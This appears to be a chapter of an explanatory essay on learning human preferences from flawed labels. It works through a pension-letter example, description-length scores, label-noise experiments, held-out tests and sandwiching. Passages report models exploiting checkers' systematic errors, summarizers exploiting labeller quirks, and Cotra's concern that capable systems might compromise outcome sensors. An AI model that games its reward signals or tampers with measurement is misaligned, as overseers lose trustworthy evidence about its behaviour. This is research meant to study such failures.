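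The conjecture matters less for the pension firm than it might seem. On the reasonable account, the reward is *q* and the planner adds the bonus *b*. On a rival account, which is the imitative model, the reward is *q* + *b* and the planner adds nothing. The two accounts differ only in where they put *b*, so there is little reason to expect one to be much shorter than the other. If anything, the rival is slightly simpler, because its planner does not have to add anything.

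### Replies that add an assumption

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. These *normative assumptions*, as the paper calls them, concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One reply that is consistent with the theorem is to give the machine the same assumptions.

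Nobody knows how many labelled examples a system would need to tell preferences from biases. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few examples, such as a case of anchoring labelled as a bias, give the system a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and fiction. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases share so many of the same brain processes that a few examples don't separate them, and the system fails as soon as it meets cases that people haven't labelled. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste. A liking for confident letters looks much the same, so it would be hard to classify even for a system that could recognise most biases.

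Today's language models can discuss biases and preferences much as people do, which makes the optimistic scenario more plausible than it was in 2020. But they may not tell the two apart correctly where people disagree about which is which.

Appealing to what people say about their choices doesn't solve the problem either, because what they say is also behaviour and so is already in Christiano's table. Suppose the labeller rereads a pair of letters and says, "I shouldn't have picked that one." The account in which the labeller never errs can explain this as something they like to say, perhaps to seem careful. The remark is evidence of a mistake only if the firm assumes that it is sincere and correct.

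*Normative assumptions*, a post about regret, argues that if people are always right about what they regret, and their actions keep matching their stated wants, then the simplest remaining explanation is that they are mostly rational. An account on which they act on one set of wants and talk about another is more complicated. Simplicity therefore starts to help once we assume that expressed regret is accurate. But people also express regret for other reasons, and according to the same post, whether to believe them depends on the context in complicated ways. A full description of when to believe them would be long, and a simplicity prior penalises length. Asking people what they value has the same weakness, according to a follow-up post also called *Normative assumptions*, because people sometimes lie and often contradict themselves.

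In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. A difference between the two may point to a bias. For example, people tend to act less patiently than they say they want to. Martin expects this method to need some labelled examples too, but perhaps far fewer. It would help the pension firm only if a confident tone affected the labeller's approval of letters less than their choices between them, and the tone might well affect both equally.

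Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are very strong, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She may want to win the money or to flatter Bob by letting him win. She calls his bet. If she judged her chances from the cards, she expected to win, so she wanted the money. If she judged them from Bob's manner, she expected to lose, so she wanted him to win. She takes the same action in both cases, so an observer would need to know how she judged her chances to infer what she wanted.

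Even a complete description of how a person makes choices may not separate their preferences from their mistakes, since somebody still has to work out what each part of the process stands for. Armstrong describes a machine whose entire program is to press button A until an outsider flips a switch, then press button B until the next flip, and so on. Perhaps it wants to press A and the switch overrides that preference, perhaps it wants to press B and the switch frees it to do so, or perhaps the switch changes what it wants. Similarly, a brain scan might show that tone sways the labeller before they have read the figures. Most people would call that a bias, but they would be relying on a shared view that the figures ought to count for more.

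None of these replies requires a perfect description of human error. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) studies people who judge an AI's behaviour based on their beliefs about it. It shows that a developer can replace the exact model of those beliefs with a broader one, provided the broader model can represent everything the exact one can and meets a further condition called completeness. The developer still has to make an assumption, though a weaker one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that any RLHF method assumes some model of human preferences, at least implicitly, so this is true even of developers who never state their assumptions.

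### Replies that dispute the theorem's relevance

Some critics accept the theorem but think it matters little. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader argues that a single ordinary choice can rule out several of the wrong accounts. If someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, it is absurd to say they would rather have been stabbed, and probably absurd to say they didn't mind either way. The example doesn't count against the account on which people want whatever they pick. Formally, this reply also adds an assumption, but the assumption is so easy to supply that needing it is hardly an argument against learning from behaviour.

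Armstrong agrees that all three degenerate accounts are easy to exclude, for example by assuming that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always the reverse in pursuing them. But he replies that many other wrong accounts remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that excluding them all would amount to writing out the right one by hand. The reader isn't convinced, and neither of them has a test that would settle the question. Armstrong seems to be right in the pension example. Knowing that somebody prefers a sandwich to a stab wound doesn't tell us whether they want confident letters. The equally obvious assumption that people mostly choose what they want counts slightly against the reasonable account, because that account implies 300 mistakes and the imitative one implies none.

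Another NeurIPS referee observed that developers usually infer rewards to copy someone who is already good at a task, and that existing methods do this well enough without finding the true reward. This is a fair point about a firm that only sorts ordinary letters, but it doesn't apply to a firm that needs better judgements than its labeller gives.

Another objection is that the theorem considers one person's policy in isolation. If a learner also had to explain other people's behaviour, the books people write and how humans evolved, one general theory of human wants and errors might give a shorter overall description than a separate list of arbitrary choices for each person.

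Armstrong replies that the result still holds if the learner has every psychology paper and the policy of every human, because it can treat the papers as more behaviour to predict. It could predict that a psychologist will write "anchoring is a bias" without taking the sentence as information about anchoring, just as a listener can predict a dishonest politician's speech without believing it. So more text alone doesn't guarantee that the learner will adopt the reasonable interpretation. But this reply doesn't rule out that the shortest theory of human behaviour contains something like wants. If it does, a learner that predicts people well might already represent the distinction between wants and errors, and a few examples might be enough to identify it. That would be Armstrong's optimistic scenario, and only evidence about people and trained models can show how accurate it is.

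The theorem also limits the firm less if the firm defines its target differently. Armstrong and Mindermann look for a reward function behind the person's behaviour. The firm could instead aim for the labeller's second choice, made after a day with the documents and the critic's objections. Christiano's complete table already contains that choice, because it covers any sequence of observations, including that day. The firm still makes a normative assumption when it chooses this procedure over others, but it can state that assumption openly and defend it.

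But the firm has only the quick choices from the table, and these don't determine what a labeller would choose on reflection. Two labellers could pick the same letter from every possible pair when choosing quickly and still disagree after a day's thought, because one would disown their liking for a confident tone and the other would stand by it. The firm couldn't tell these two labellers apart however many quick labels it collected.

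## How the training loss scores the two models

The firm's 10,000 quick labels can't show which model is right, but a learner trained on them will still end up with one. One way to predict which is to score each candidate by the information needed to describe it plus the extra information needed to correct its predictions of the labels. The imitative model will usually score better, and its lead grows as the firm collects more pension labels.

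### Two costs in bits

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the letters. Writing 0 for the first letter of a pair and 1 for the second, the message takes 10,000 bits. If the labels follow a pattern, the sender can do better by describing a model that predicts them and then sending only what the receiver needs to correct its predictions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, set out this scheme, known as the *two-part code*. Its length is

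score(M) = L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model M, and L(D | M) is the number that describe the labels to someone who already has M. The *minimum description length principle* is to choose the model with the lowest total.

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* derives the principle from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a model after the labels have come in:

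P(M | D) = P(M) × P(D | M) / P(D).

Taking logarithms to base 2 and reversing the signs gives

−log₂ P(M | D) = −log₂ P(M) − log₂ P(D | M) + log₂ P(D).

The last term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. The other two terms on the right are lengths, because an efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for something with probability *p*, which is one bit if the probability is 1/2 and three bits if it is 1/8. The first is the number of bits needed to describe the model, which is lower for models with higher prior probability. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the labels. The most probable model therefore has the lowest total, and each bit of difference between two models' totals doubles the odds in favour of the model with the lower one.

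The *training loss* for a network that predicts labels is usually the second cost averaged over all the labels. The loss often has no term for the cost of describing the network, so that cost has to come from the network's own prior. Yang and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether this kind of reasoning about simplicity holds for very large networks. The cost of the labels is easier to work out.

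### What 300 mistakes cost the reflective model

A reflective model that was certain of its answers would give the 300 mistaken labels a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite. It therefore has to allow for mistakes, and the crudest way is to assume that each label has a 3% chance of being wrong. The loss is then −log₂ 0.97, or about 0.044 bits, for each correct label and −log₂ 0.03, or about 5.06 bits, for each mistaken one. The 9,700 correct labels add 426 bits and the 300 mistaken ones add 1,518, for a total of 1,944 bits, or 0.194 bits per label.

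The model can lower this cost by assuming more about where the mistakes occur.

| Model | Where it expects mistakes | Cost of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective | In 3% of all 10,000 pairs | 1,944 bits |
| Reflective | In 20% of the 1,500 pairs where one letter sounds surer | 1,083 bits |
| Reflective | In 40% of the 750 pairs where the surer letter is worse | 728 bits |
| Imitative | Nowhere, since it predicts every label | 0 bits |

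The imitative model therefore wins unless it takes at least 728 bits more to describe than the best reflective model in the table. Defining a confident tone from scratch could take more than that, since 728 bits is only 91 characters of plain text, but the reflective model in the third row also needs that definition to predict where mistakes are likely. The imitative model adds only the size of the bonus *b*, which might take ten or twenty bits.

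Adding labels worsens the reflective model's score relative to the imitative model's, because its penalty grows by about 0.073 bits per label while the length of its description stays the same. If the imitative model took 500 more bits to describe, it would start to score better at about 6,900 labels, and at 100,000 labels it would be almost 6,800 bits ahead. Christiano makes the general point in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* that if developers keep collecting data that contain mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training will converge on the model that predicts the labelling process, however good the prior is.

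That claim is about unlimited data, and critics of such arguments point out that real training is far from that limit. Developers stop training early, and they usually start from a network already trained on a huge amount of text. Either could keep a network closer to the reflective model at 10,000 labels, but the calculation shows that fitting the labels would still move it away from that model.

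### Removing the mistakes or correcting them

If the firm removes the 300 mistaken labels, both models predict the remaining 9,700 perfectly and have zero loss on them. Which model training favors then depends only on the prior.

When the firm removes 90% of the mistakes, leaving 30, the reflective model's penalty falls by only 78%, to 162 bits. The model now assigns a probability of 30/480 to a mistake in each of the 480 remaining pairs where the surer letter is worse. Because rarer mistakes get a lower probability, the penalty per mistake rises from 2.4 bits to 5.4.

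Christiano suggests judging only comparisons where people are confident that one answer is better, which could remove mistakes without the reflective labels the firm lacks. A comment under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the same idea as training against a model only when its answer is "unambiguously worse". This would work in the pension example. The labeller errs only when the surer letter is worse by less than *b*, so with the bonus added that letter seems better by less than *b*. If the firm drops every pair in which the chosen letter seemed better by less than *b*, it removes all 300 mistakes, along with many correct labels on close pairs. The firm would need a rough idea of how large the bonus is, and it would discard the pairs on which the two models disagree.

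Correcting the 300 labels favours the reflective model more than removing them does, because the imitative model then gets those pairs wrong. If the imitative model keeps its answers, its loss is lowest when it assigns a 300-in-1,050 chance of a mistake to each pair where it picks the surer letter. This adds 906 bits to its loss, and the labels would favour the reflective model by that amount. The corrected labels would also fit a model that imitates the labeller together with whoever made the corrections, and that model would repeat any mistake that both people make.

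### A model that contains both the judgement and the error

One natural way to build the imitative model is to have it work out *q*, then which letter sounds more confident, and then add *b*. This model contains the reflective judgement and the rule by which the person errs as separate parts. It incurs no penalty for the labels, and its description is about as long as that of any other imitative model.

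So the model with the best score may already contain *q*, which is what the firm wants to know. But training on the labels rewards only the final sum, and the labels contain no evidence that the firm would rather see *q*. The model also need not represent *q* as a separate quantity, since a network could compute the sum without separating quality from tone.

Statisticians have long used models with two such parts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the true labels and the reliability of each annotator together. The basic version can separate the two because it assumes that annotators who judge the same case make their mistakes independently. If the firm hired ten labellers who all overrated a confident tone, the model would treat the labels they agreed on as true and count the bonus as part of quality.

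*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* tries to train both parts deliberately, for an AI that answers factual questions. Christiano supposes that the AI's knowledge of the world takes a trillion bits to describe, that translating it honestly into words adds 10,000 bits, and that predicting a human's answer instead adds only 1,000, because the AI already knows a lot about humans. The honest model then starts with a 9,000-bit disadvantage, even if every label is correct.

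His proposal is a model with two outputs, one honest and one that predicts the human. Training first settles both outputs and half of the knowledge, which takes N/2 + 11,000 bits to specify. It then fills in the other half, which includes the facts about how humans answer, but allows only versions in which the two outputs agree on a set of reliable labels. If only one in 2^10,000 possible accounts of humans meets this condition, the second half takes N/2 − 10,000 bits instead of N/2. The total is then N + 1,000 bits, the same as for a model that only predicts the human.

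Even if this works, it only removes the honest output's disadvantage. To make training favour that output, Christiano adds cases where a quick labeller makes a mistake and a slower, better-equipped procedure finds the right answer. A predictor of the quick labeller then no longer fits, but a predictor of the slower procedure does. He assumes this predictor takes 2,000 bits, which would make the pair he wants N + 1,000 bits in total and the pair that predicts only the slower procedure N + 2,000. He calls these assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and the post a work in progress. Nobody has measured these numbers, so they illustrate how the proposal could work but aren't evidence that it does.

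### Why random errors do less harm

Suppose the labeller's 300 mistakes had been misclicks, spread at random over the 10,000 pairs. The reflective model would still have a loss of 1,944 bits, but now no rule about the letters could do better. A model could memorise the mistakes, but a list of which pairs are wrong takes about 1,940 bits, so memorising them saves almost nothing. Large networks can memorise such labels anyway, but they learn nothing from doing so that applies to new letters.

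The imitative model still has the lower training loss when the labels contain random errors as well as systematic ones. If the labeller also pressed the wrong button in 2% of all pairs, both models' losses would rise, and the imitative model's lead would fall only from 728 bits to about 624.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow without limit, even if some labels switch at random to a wrong answer, with each wrong answer equally likely. With K possible answers, the result holds provided that fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels switch. For a choice between two letters, the threshold is one half. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of error.

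*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) distinguishes two of those other kinds. In *class-conditional noise*, the chance of a mistake depends only on the right answer, for example when the labeller leans towards whichever letter is on the left. In *instance-dependent noise*, it depends on the case itself. The labeller's weakness for a confident tone is instance-dependent, and the usual mathematical results don't cover this kind of noise.

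### The dispute over networks that ignore noisy labels

Yudkowsky has argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns to predict their ratings as accurately as possible will learn the errors too. Online critics of this argument often cite *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which tested image classifiers trained on data with far more wrong labels than right ones. On handwritten digits, a network still scored over 90% when trained with a hundred randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The critics say that if networks can perform well despite that much error, a few biased ratings should reduce accuracy only slightly.

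Rolnick and colleagues also tested labeling mistakes that followed a pattern. They added twenty noisy labels for each clean one and made some wrong digits more common than others, including those that networks most often confuse with the right one. Accuracy stayed high as long as the right label was slightly more common than any wrong one. When the most common wrong label became as frequent as the right one, accuracy fell to about 50%.

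Defenders of the worry think this supports their side, because the right label won by still being the most frequent, and the test counted only each network's top answer. A network that sees 20% of ones labelled as sevens can learn the error exactly, giving "seven" a probability of 20% for those images, and still score perfectly. The critics answer that "one digit in five is mislabelled as a seven" is itself a simple, regular error, so if such errors did harm, accuracy should fall steadily as they became more common. They add that accuracy fell in some of the experiments while the right label was still in the majority, which an account based only on top answers doesn't predict. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that such losses occur because noisy labels largely cancel each other out and leave a weaker signal to learn from.

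The experiments can't settle the dispute, because the mistakes in them could depend on which digit an image showed but not on anything else about the image. In the pension example, how common the mistakes are depends on how finely a learner can sort the pairs. Mistakes make up 3% of all labels and 40% of the labels where the surer letter is worse. A learner that could recognise those pairs but not the size of the gap in quality would still give the better letter as its top answer every time. Where the gap is also smaller than *b*, every label is wrong, so a learner that can measure the gap will give the wrong answer with full confidence. On this reasoning, the critics are right about a learner that can't measure the gap but wrong about one that can, so more capable models may not fix the problem.

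Counting top answers is also a poor guide to RLHF, where the sizes of the scores matter. Developers usually give each answer a score and assume that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the two scores (the *Bradley-Terry model*). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a bias from annotators' condition while they work would pass straight into those scores, and gives the example of a preference that shifts from 50% to 53%. That shift corresponds to a score difference of about 0.12, which would hardly show up in a test of accuracy but would be enough to decide between two drafts of equal quality.

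### Experiments with patterned errors since 2025

In most of the more recent experiments, errors with a pattern do more damage than the same number of random ones. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to choose between options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. With clean labels it was right 86.9% of the time. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Replacing 20% with the option the model was most likely to confuse with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points, nearly as much as the 8.7 points lost when 40% were wrong at random.

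About 80% of the labels for each option were still right in that experiment, so patterned errors did harm well before they reached a majority. This is evidence against generalising from Rolnick and colleagues' finding that errors towards easily confused digits did slightly less harm than errors towards random ones. But each of Khan and Misri's noisy results comes from a single training run on fewer than 3,000 examples, and language models wrote all the labels. Khan and Misri also used the test items to identify which options the model confused, which may exaggerate the difference.

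Research on automatic checkers makes the same distinction. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a program checks a language model's answers and rewards those it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, notes that a model can learn to trigger a checker's systematic errors but not its random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers made a checker accept wrong answers when a particular trigger was present. With a trigger involving "python", training collapsed when the checker always made the mistake. When it made the mistake 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the model didn't exploit the mistake at all. This gives the critics some support, since a mistake made only half the time did almost no harm. But the labeller's error is a harder case, because it occurs every time the gap is small enough.

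Not every systematic error is dangerous. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models, which score answers, on graded ratings. It reports that shifting the ratings systematically barely affected accuracy, while randomizing half of them lowered it to about 76% on one benchmark. The paper calls the shift a calibration error. An annotator who rates every preference a step too strongly makes this sort of error, which doesn't favor any kind of answer, whereas a bonus for confidence favors confident answers.

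At least some errors in real preference data seem to be of the harmful kind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators' inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions instead of averaging out. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. That doesn't establish which verdicts were right, but random errors alone would rarely reverse so many.

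The closest test of the two-part score gives it only partial support. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained language models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the correct solution's share of the total probability a model gave to it and to every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, it scored 48.8%, so the correct solutions had no advantage. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share was about 55% to 57% when the errors were unpredictable, and fell to about 44% when the model could learn to predict the error from the problem. Even then,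 the correct solution remained more probable than the particular wrong one in the training data.

These results fit the part of the score that concerns the labels, since errors that a model can predict add nothing to its loss. The part that concerns the description fits the evidence less well. Krestnikov varied how many numbers a model had to store to apply a false rule, from 1 to 64. If longer rules were at a disadvantage, the correct share should have risen with the length of the rule. It fell from 55.6% to 51.3%, and he withdrew his earlier claim that models prefer truth because it compresses better.

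## Why a held-out set cannot settle the choice

Developers usually keep some labelled cases out of training, as a *held-out set* or *dev set*, and prefer the model that does best on those. The pension firm could have the same person label another 1,000 pairs of letters for this purpose. That would protect against several kinds of failure, but it wouldn't help the firm avoid the imitative model.

### What a held-out set is good for

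A large network can memorise all 10,000 labels without learning anything about letters. It would then do no better than a coin toss on pairs it has never seen, so a held-out set exposes the problem. Held-out cases also help developers choose settings that they can't choose from the training loss, such as when to stop training, since more training nearly always lowers that loss. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this for some of their comparison models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They tried eight learning rates (which control how far each training step changes the model's numbers) and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out examples.

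A held-out test works under two conditions. Its cases must be drawn at random from the pool on which people will use the model, and their labels must be the answers the developers want. If both hold, 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes, because a model that is right 90% of the time will usually score between 88% and 92%. A shop that forecasts its customers' snap choices can meet both conditions. The pension firm fails the second because it wants reflective judgements but its labels are quick ones, and it will also fail the first once it uses the model on the target letters.

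### Scoring the two models on held-out letters

Suppose the 1,000 new pairs have the same make-up as the original 10,000, so 30 of their labels are mistaken.

| Pairs and labels used for the test | Imitative model | Reflective model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 held-out pairs, quick labels | 100% | 97% |
| The 970 of them without mistakes, quick labels | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 held-out pairs, reflective labels | 97% | 100% |
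| Target pairs, reflective labels | 60% | 100% |

The firm can compute only the first row, which favours the wrong model. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen pairs include no mistaken label is less than one in a trillion. A larger held-out set would only make the firm more certain of the wrong choice.

The same bias affects the choice of settings. If a firm used these held-out labels to decide when to stop training, the score would rise as the network learned the bonus for a confident tone. The firm would therefore keep training and lose any protection that stopping early might have given.

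If the firm could find and remove the 30 mistaken pairs, it would get the second row, where the models tie. Changing how it calculates the score would not break the tie. Let *f* and *g* be two models, and let S be the set of all cases that somebody can label. If *f*(x) = *g*(x) for every x in S, then any test that uses only the models' answers on cases in S, and the labels for those cases, gives both models the same result, whether it measures accuracy or loss, or gives extra weight to close pairs. To choose between *f* and *g*, the firm needs other evidence, such as an inspection of how each network computes its answers, or a prior reason to favour one of them.

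### Models that tie on one test and diverge on the next

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish the same two situations. In one, the wrong model scores better on the held-out labels. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped on held-out photographs from the same source, but would be missing if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

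In the other situation, many models do equally well on the held-out data, and the training process returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues call such a process *underspecified*. In their simplest example, an epidemic, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast infected people spread the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2.5. A forecaster can't tell these two cases apart from early case counts, however many days are held out. But in the standard equations for an epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 6% in the second.

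The effect also appears in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary held-out images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on pixelated ones. Ten models for detecting eye disease also differed more from one another on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test.

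The researchers could measure these differences because they had correct labels for the new images. The pension firm has none for its target letters, but it can still compare models' answers. On average, a pair of the 50 classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of images that showed objects in unfamiliar settings. If the firm trained its model ten times and the versions disagreed about many target letters, it would know that its held-out score did not determine how a model handles those letters, but not which version to trust. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since all ten could have learned the bonus for tone.

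### Asking the same people again

Instead of using held-out labels, a firm might ask people to compare the finished system's letters with an older system's, but the problem remains if those people also supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". A good result shows that the system has learned to satisfy the labellers, not that their judgements capture what the developers care about. Training also rewards the system for exploiting any quirks in how the labellers work.

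After Ziegler and colleagues trained summarising models on 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers suggest that some labellers checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The labellers' preferences alone couldn't show whether the summaries were good or merely easy to approve, so the researchers printed samples for readers to judge.

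A second group of judges can reveal that something is wrong with the labels. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the hired labellers only 46% of the time. Guessing would produce 25% agreement. The labellers may have applied a different standard or been less careful. But the researchers also made their choices fairly quickly, so those choices can't be treated as what the labellers would have said on reflection.

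### What reflective labels would buy

The firm could instead collect reflective labels for some of the held-out pairs. Suppose it has trained one model and wants to know whether that model is the imitative one. On a randomly chosen ordinary pair, the imitative model differs from the reflective label 3% of the time. The chance that 100 such labels show no difference is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048,

or about 4.8%. A hundred reflective labels would therefore usually expose a model that any number of quick labels would endorse. At Ought's figure of five hours each, they would take 500 hours of work.

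The firm needs fewer labels if it picks pairs on which the two models disagree more often.

| Where the firm draws its pairs | How often the models disagree | Reflective labels needed to keep the chance of seeing no difference below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary pairs | 3% | 99 |
| Ordinary pairs where one letter sounds surer | 20% | 14 |
| Target pairs | 40% | 6 |
| Pairs on which two candidate models disagree | 100% | 1 |

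The firm can use the second row only if it already suspects that tone is the problem, and the last row only if it has both models and one of them is actually the reflective model.

Real tests would need more labels than this, because real models also make other mistakes. If each model were wrong on a further 5% of pairs for unrelated reasons, the reflective model would miss about 5 of 100 reflective labels and the imitative one about 8, and chance could easily reverse that order. The firm would learn more by looking at which labels each model misses. If a model's wrong answers mostly match the person's quick labels and involve a letter that sounds more confident, the model has probably learned the person's mistake.

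### Target cases that nobody can judge on reflection

The 4.8% applies only to pairs like the ones from which the firm drew its sample. Suppose one target pair in ten concerns a new kind of fund that the labeller couldn't assess even after a day with the documents. The firm can then draw its sample only from the other nine-tenths. If the model matches all 100 reflective labels there, the firm can be 95% confident that it is wrong on less than about 3% of those pairs. It has learned nothing about the remaining tenth, so the model's overall error rate could be as high as

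0.9 × 3% + 10% = 12.7%.

With 1,000 reflective labels instead of 100, the first term would shrink from 2.7% to about 0.3%, but the second would stay at 10%.

A model that predicts what the person would say after a day with the documents would fit every reflective label. It would still fail on that tenth, because there it would repeat whatever mistakes the person was still making after the day of study. The argument about *f* and *g* applies again, with S now being the set of cases for which somebody can collect a reflective label.

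These cases may matter out of proportion to their number, because a search for high-scoring letters tends to pick ones the model overrates, and the firm has no labels to correct the model's ratings of the new funds.

### Facts that events can check

For factual questions, later events sometimes provide a label that nobody could have given at the time. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) uses stock prices as an example. Researchers could train one model on feedback from analysts and another with hindsight about which stocks went up over a year, then compare the two. They don't always have to wait a year, because they can use old forecasts and keep the outcomes out of training. However, a language model may already have read about those outcomes.

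The firm can check parts of a pension letter against later events in the same way. If the letter states that the client will pay no tax on a withdrawal, the tax bill will show whether that was true, and ten years of returns will show how the recommended fund performed. But neither will show whether the chance of a larger pension was worth the risk of a smaller one. Someone has to judge that, and such judgements are what the firm was trying to learn. A client who later regrets the choice may have taken a sensible risk that turned out badly, or may now care about different things.

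A firm can test a factual answer by finding better instruments or waiting for the result, but it can test a preference only by asking for more reflection. This is a reason to separate the letters' claims from their recommendations, because outside evidence can catch mistakes in the claims even if the labeller never would. However, outcomes are not always a reliable check on facts. Cotra finds it scary to rely entirely on medium- and long-run outcomes to train highly capable systems, since the systems might eventually compromise the cameras and sensors that people use to measure those outcomes.

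### Experts in the place of reflection

Researchers can't test a model on cases that nobody can judge, so they substitute cases where someone knows the answer but keeps it out of training. Cotra proposes *sandwiching*, which uses a model whose ability at some task lies between that of two groups of people. The group that knows less than the model tries to train it, and the group that knows more then assesses the result. For example, people who speak only English and have a French dictionary could try to match bilingual people at training a translation model.

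Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe this as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts adjust the model without help from experts until they are convinced that it works. The experts then check it, and in the outer loop the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt for tasks it wasn't developed on. This requirement matters because researchers who revise a method until the experts approve are using the experts' verdicts as a held-out set, and they may end up with a method that suits only the tasks on which experts can give a verdict.

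A commenter on Cotra's post suggests creating the less able group by giving capable people too little time or withholding relevant facts. This comes close to the pension example, where the same person gives the quick and the reflective judgements. Bowman and colleagues used a similar setup in one of their tasks. People had five minutes to answer a question about a story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and could ask a chat assistant for help. Their accuracy rose from 49% without the assistant to 77% with it, compared with a published estimate of 93.5% for readers without the time limit.

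Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in ways that limit what this result supports. They told participants the right answer after each question, which is impossible when nobody knows it, and they didn't train the model further on what people learned from it. They also excluded two of their ten participants for doing too well unaided. Some participants accepted false claims because the assistant sounded confident, the same mistake the pension labeller made.

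We also can't assume that a method which helps with one model will help with a better one. The assistant in that experiment got only 59% of the reading questions right when asked directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a model that was already highly accurate, and the forms of assistance it tested gave human judges no overall advantage. Cotra expects that methods which have worked across many tasks and levels of skill will probably keep working when models become slightly better than the best experts. This is a reasonable guess, but sandwiching can't test it because sandwiching requires experts who know more than the model.

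A good sandwiching result would show that people can get expert-quality judgements from a model without having the expertise themselves, but it would be weaker evidence about preferences. Another commenter on Cotra's post points out that people largely agree on the standards for judging medical advice, so a success there would bypass disputes about what makes an outcome good. An expert on pensions knows more than the labeller about tax, but that doesn't make them an authority on how the labeller would weigh security against growth after a week's thought.

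*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) moves the design closer to preferences. In its experiments, a user without software expertise has an intention that they can't fully specify, and an expert who took no part in the work judges how well the final document matches that intention. Because the expert needs a fixed intention to compare the document with, the design tests whether a method can bring out what the user already wants. It doesn't test whether the user would still want it after more thought.

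### Easy cases for training and hard ones for testing

Another stand-in uses cases that people can label correctly for training, and harder ones for testing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on science questions for children in grades 3 to 5 and tested them on grade 8 questions, and did the same with high-school and college questions. They measured success as

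(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised),

where each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy ones, on hard ones, or on none. If these accuracies were 59%, 60% and 50%, training on easy questions would have recovered nine-tenths of the benefit of training on hard ones. In their experiments the figure was usually between 70% and 100%.

The pension firm could run a version of this test. It would train the network only on pairs where one letter is much better, which the person labels correctly, and then test it on close pairs with reflective labels. The two models agree on all the training pairs, so the result would show which of them the network's prior favours, at least for letters of this kind.

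The published results don't answer that question for the firm. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) distinguishes hard tasks that people can't label from hard tasks that they label unreliably. The school questions test the first problem, and their labels are the correct answers, so the models had no particular person's mistakes to imitate. The firm has the second problem, and would have to discard its close pairs to turn it into the first. Hase and colleagues also found signs that the benefit may fade as the gap between easy and hard questions widens, but they could test this only on questions for which people have reliable answers.

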